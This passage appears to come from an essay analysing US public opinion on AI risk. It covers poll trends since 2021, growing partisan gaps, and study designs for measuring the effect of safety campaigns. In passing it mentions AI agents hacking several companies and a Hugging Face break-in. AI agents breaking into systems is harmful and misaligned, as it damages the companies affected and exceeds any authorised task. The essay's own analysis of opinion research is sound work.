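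Worry about jobs falls somewhere between worry about household bills and worry about extinction. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main fear was losing his job to self-driving trucks. A local petition can't stop that, so he would need a national law. Someone worried about losing control of AI would need one too, though probably a different one. The two might still support the same legislation, as people with and without a fear of catastrophe did in the Engagious groups.

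### What moved opinion

Opinion on AI has become much more negative since 2021, though that alone doesn't show that campaigns contributed. Pew Research Center has asked Americans six times, in almost the same words, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

| Survey | More concerned | More excited |
|---|---|---|
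| November 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% |

Nearly all the change came in the first half of 2023. ChatGPT had appeared two weeks before the December 2022 survey, so most Americans first tried it during those months. The CAIS statement also came out then. Ipsos found a sudden shift between its 2022 and 2023 surveys and little change since, and attributes the shift to ChatGPT. That seems right, because public warnings about extinction were less widespread than ChatGPT and mostly in English, which makes them a poor explanation for a shift found in a survey of dozens of countries.

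Concern then stayed flat for three years, while AI in Context, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and dozens of other projects attracted audiences. National polls are too imprecise to detect the effect of these projects, so the flat trend isn't evidence that they failed. If every one of the 8.9 million views of the "AI 2027" video came from a different American adult, and one viewer in ten became concerned as a result, the national share of concerned adults would rise by about a third of a percentage point, which is well within the AP-NORC poll's margin of error of 2.9 points.

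Other polls show different trends. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes toward AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. Pew's numbers barely moved over the same period. Campaigners who want to claim credit for a rise and critics who want to point to a fall can each find a poll that supports them.

Concern has also become more politically divided. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. If warnings or incidents had persuaded everyone equally, conservatives would have become more worried too. Perhaps liberals saw more of the warnings or found them more convincing, as they did in the Engagious groups. They may also have come to associate AI with Trump and with billionaires they distrust.

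The partisan gap may have widened further in September. In a poll from late May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's late September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious that month. The Trump administration attacked "doomers" between the May and September polls, which would be expected to widen the gap. But the pollsters asked these questions in different ways, which could produce some of the gap.

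The overall figure hardly changed. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put it at 63% in February, close to AP-NORC's 64% in September, though Pew offered a "not sure" answer that 16% chose. Between the two polls, AI agents hacked several companies, company leaders called for a slowdown, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Trump called the fears a hoax. Some of these events would push the figure up and others down, so several large effects could have offset each other.

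The Politico result of 63% comes from a single poll, so it can't show that hostility to AI grew after the attacks began, as Nolan and Forlini suggest it did. On 16 September, when the attacks had barely started, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents already saw at least a moderate risk.

### Data that could separate the causes

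Tracking changes in public opinion first requires asking identical questions repeatedly. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI are rare because most surveys offer a single snapshot. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked the same core questions in February–March and June–July 2026, surveying about 1,300 people each time. A third round would show how opinion changed over a period that includes September's events. Monthly rounds would be much better, since a hack, a resignation and a presidential speech could all occur within four months.

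The questions should also cover several dangers separately. A campaign about extinction ought to raise fear of extinction more than worry about electricity bills. If both rise together, growing dislike of AI companies in general is the more likely cause. Rethink Priorities' open question is well suited to this, because someone who names AI without being shown a list has probably already come across the idea. Repeating it in Britain would need only about 1,500 people.

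It would also help to interview the same people repeatedly and ask what they had seen. If only those who had heard about the Hugging Face break-in became more worried, the news would be a plausible cause but not a proven one, because worried people read more news about AI. A pollster can avoid this problem by offering to pay randomly chosen panel members to watch a particular video, then comparing everyone chosen, including those who accepted but never watched, with the rest of the panel.

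A campaign could test its effect by advertising only in randomly chosen towns or districts and comparing them with the rest. Measuring the difference with polls alone would be expensive. If the advertisements reached 20% of adults and 5% of those people became concerned as a result, the share of adults who are concerned would rise by only one percentage point. Detecting that reliably would take about 39,000 interviews in each group, and more because neighbours tend to think alike.

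Counting actions costs less than interviewing people. Messages to legislators usually include the sender's address, and an email tool can record which video each visitor came from. A group like ControlAI could therefore compare the number of messages from districts where it did and did not advertise. If one voter in 10,000 normally writes and the campaign doubles that, a poll would miss the increase, but a legislator's office would easily notice it.
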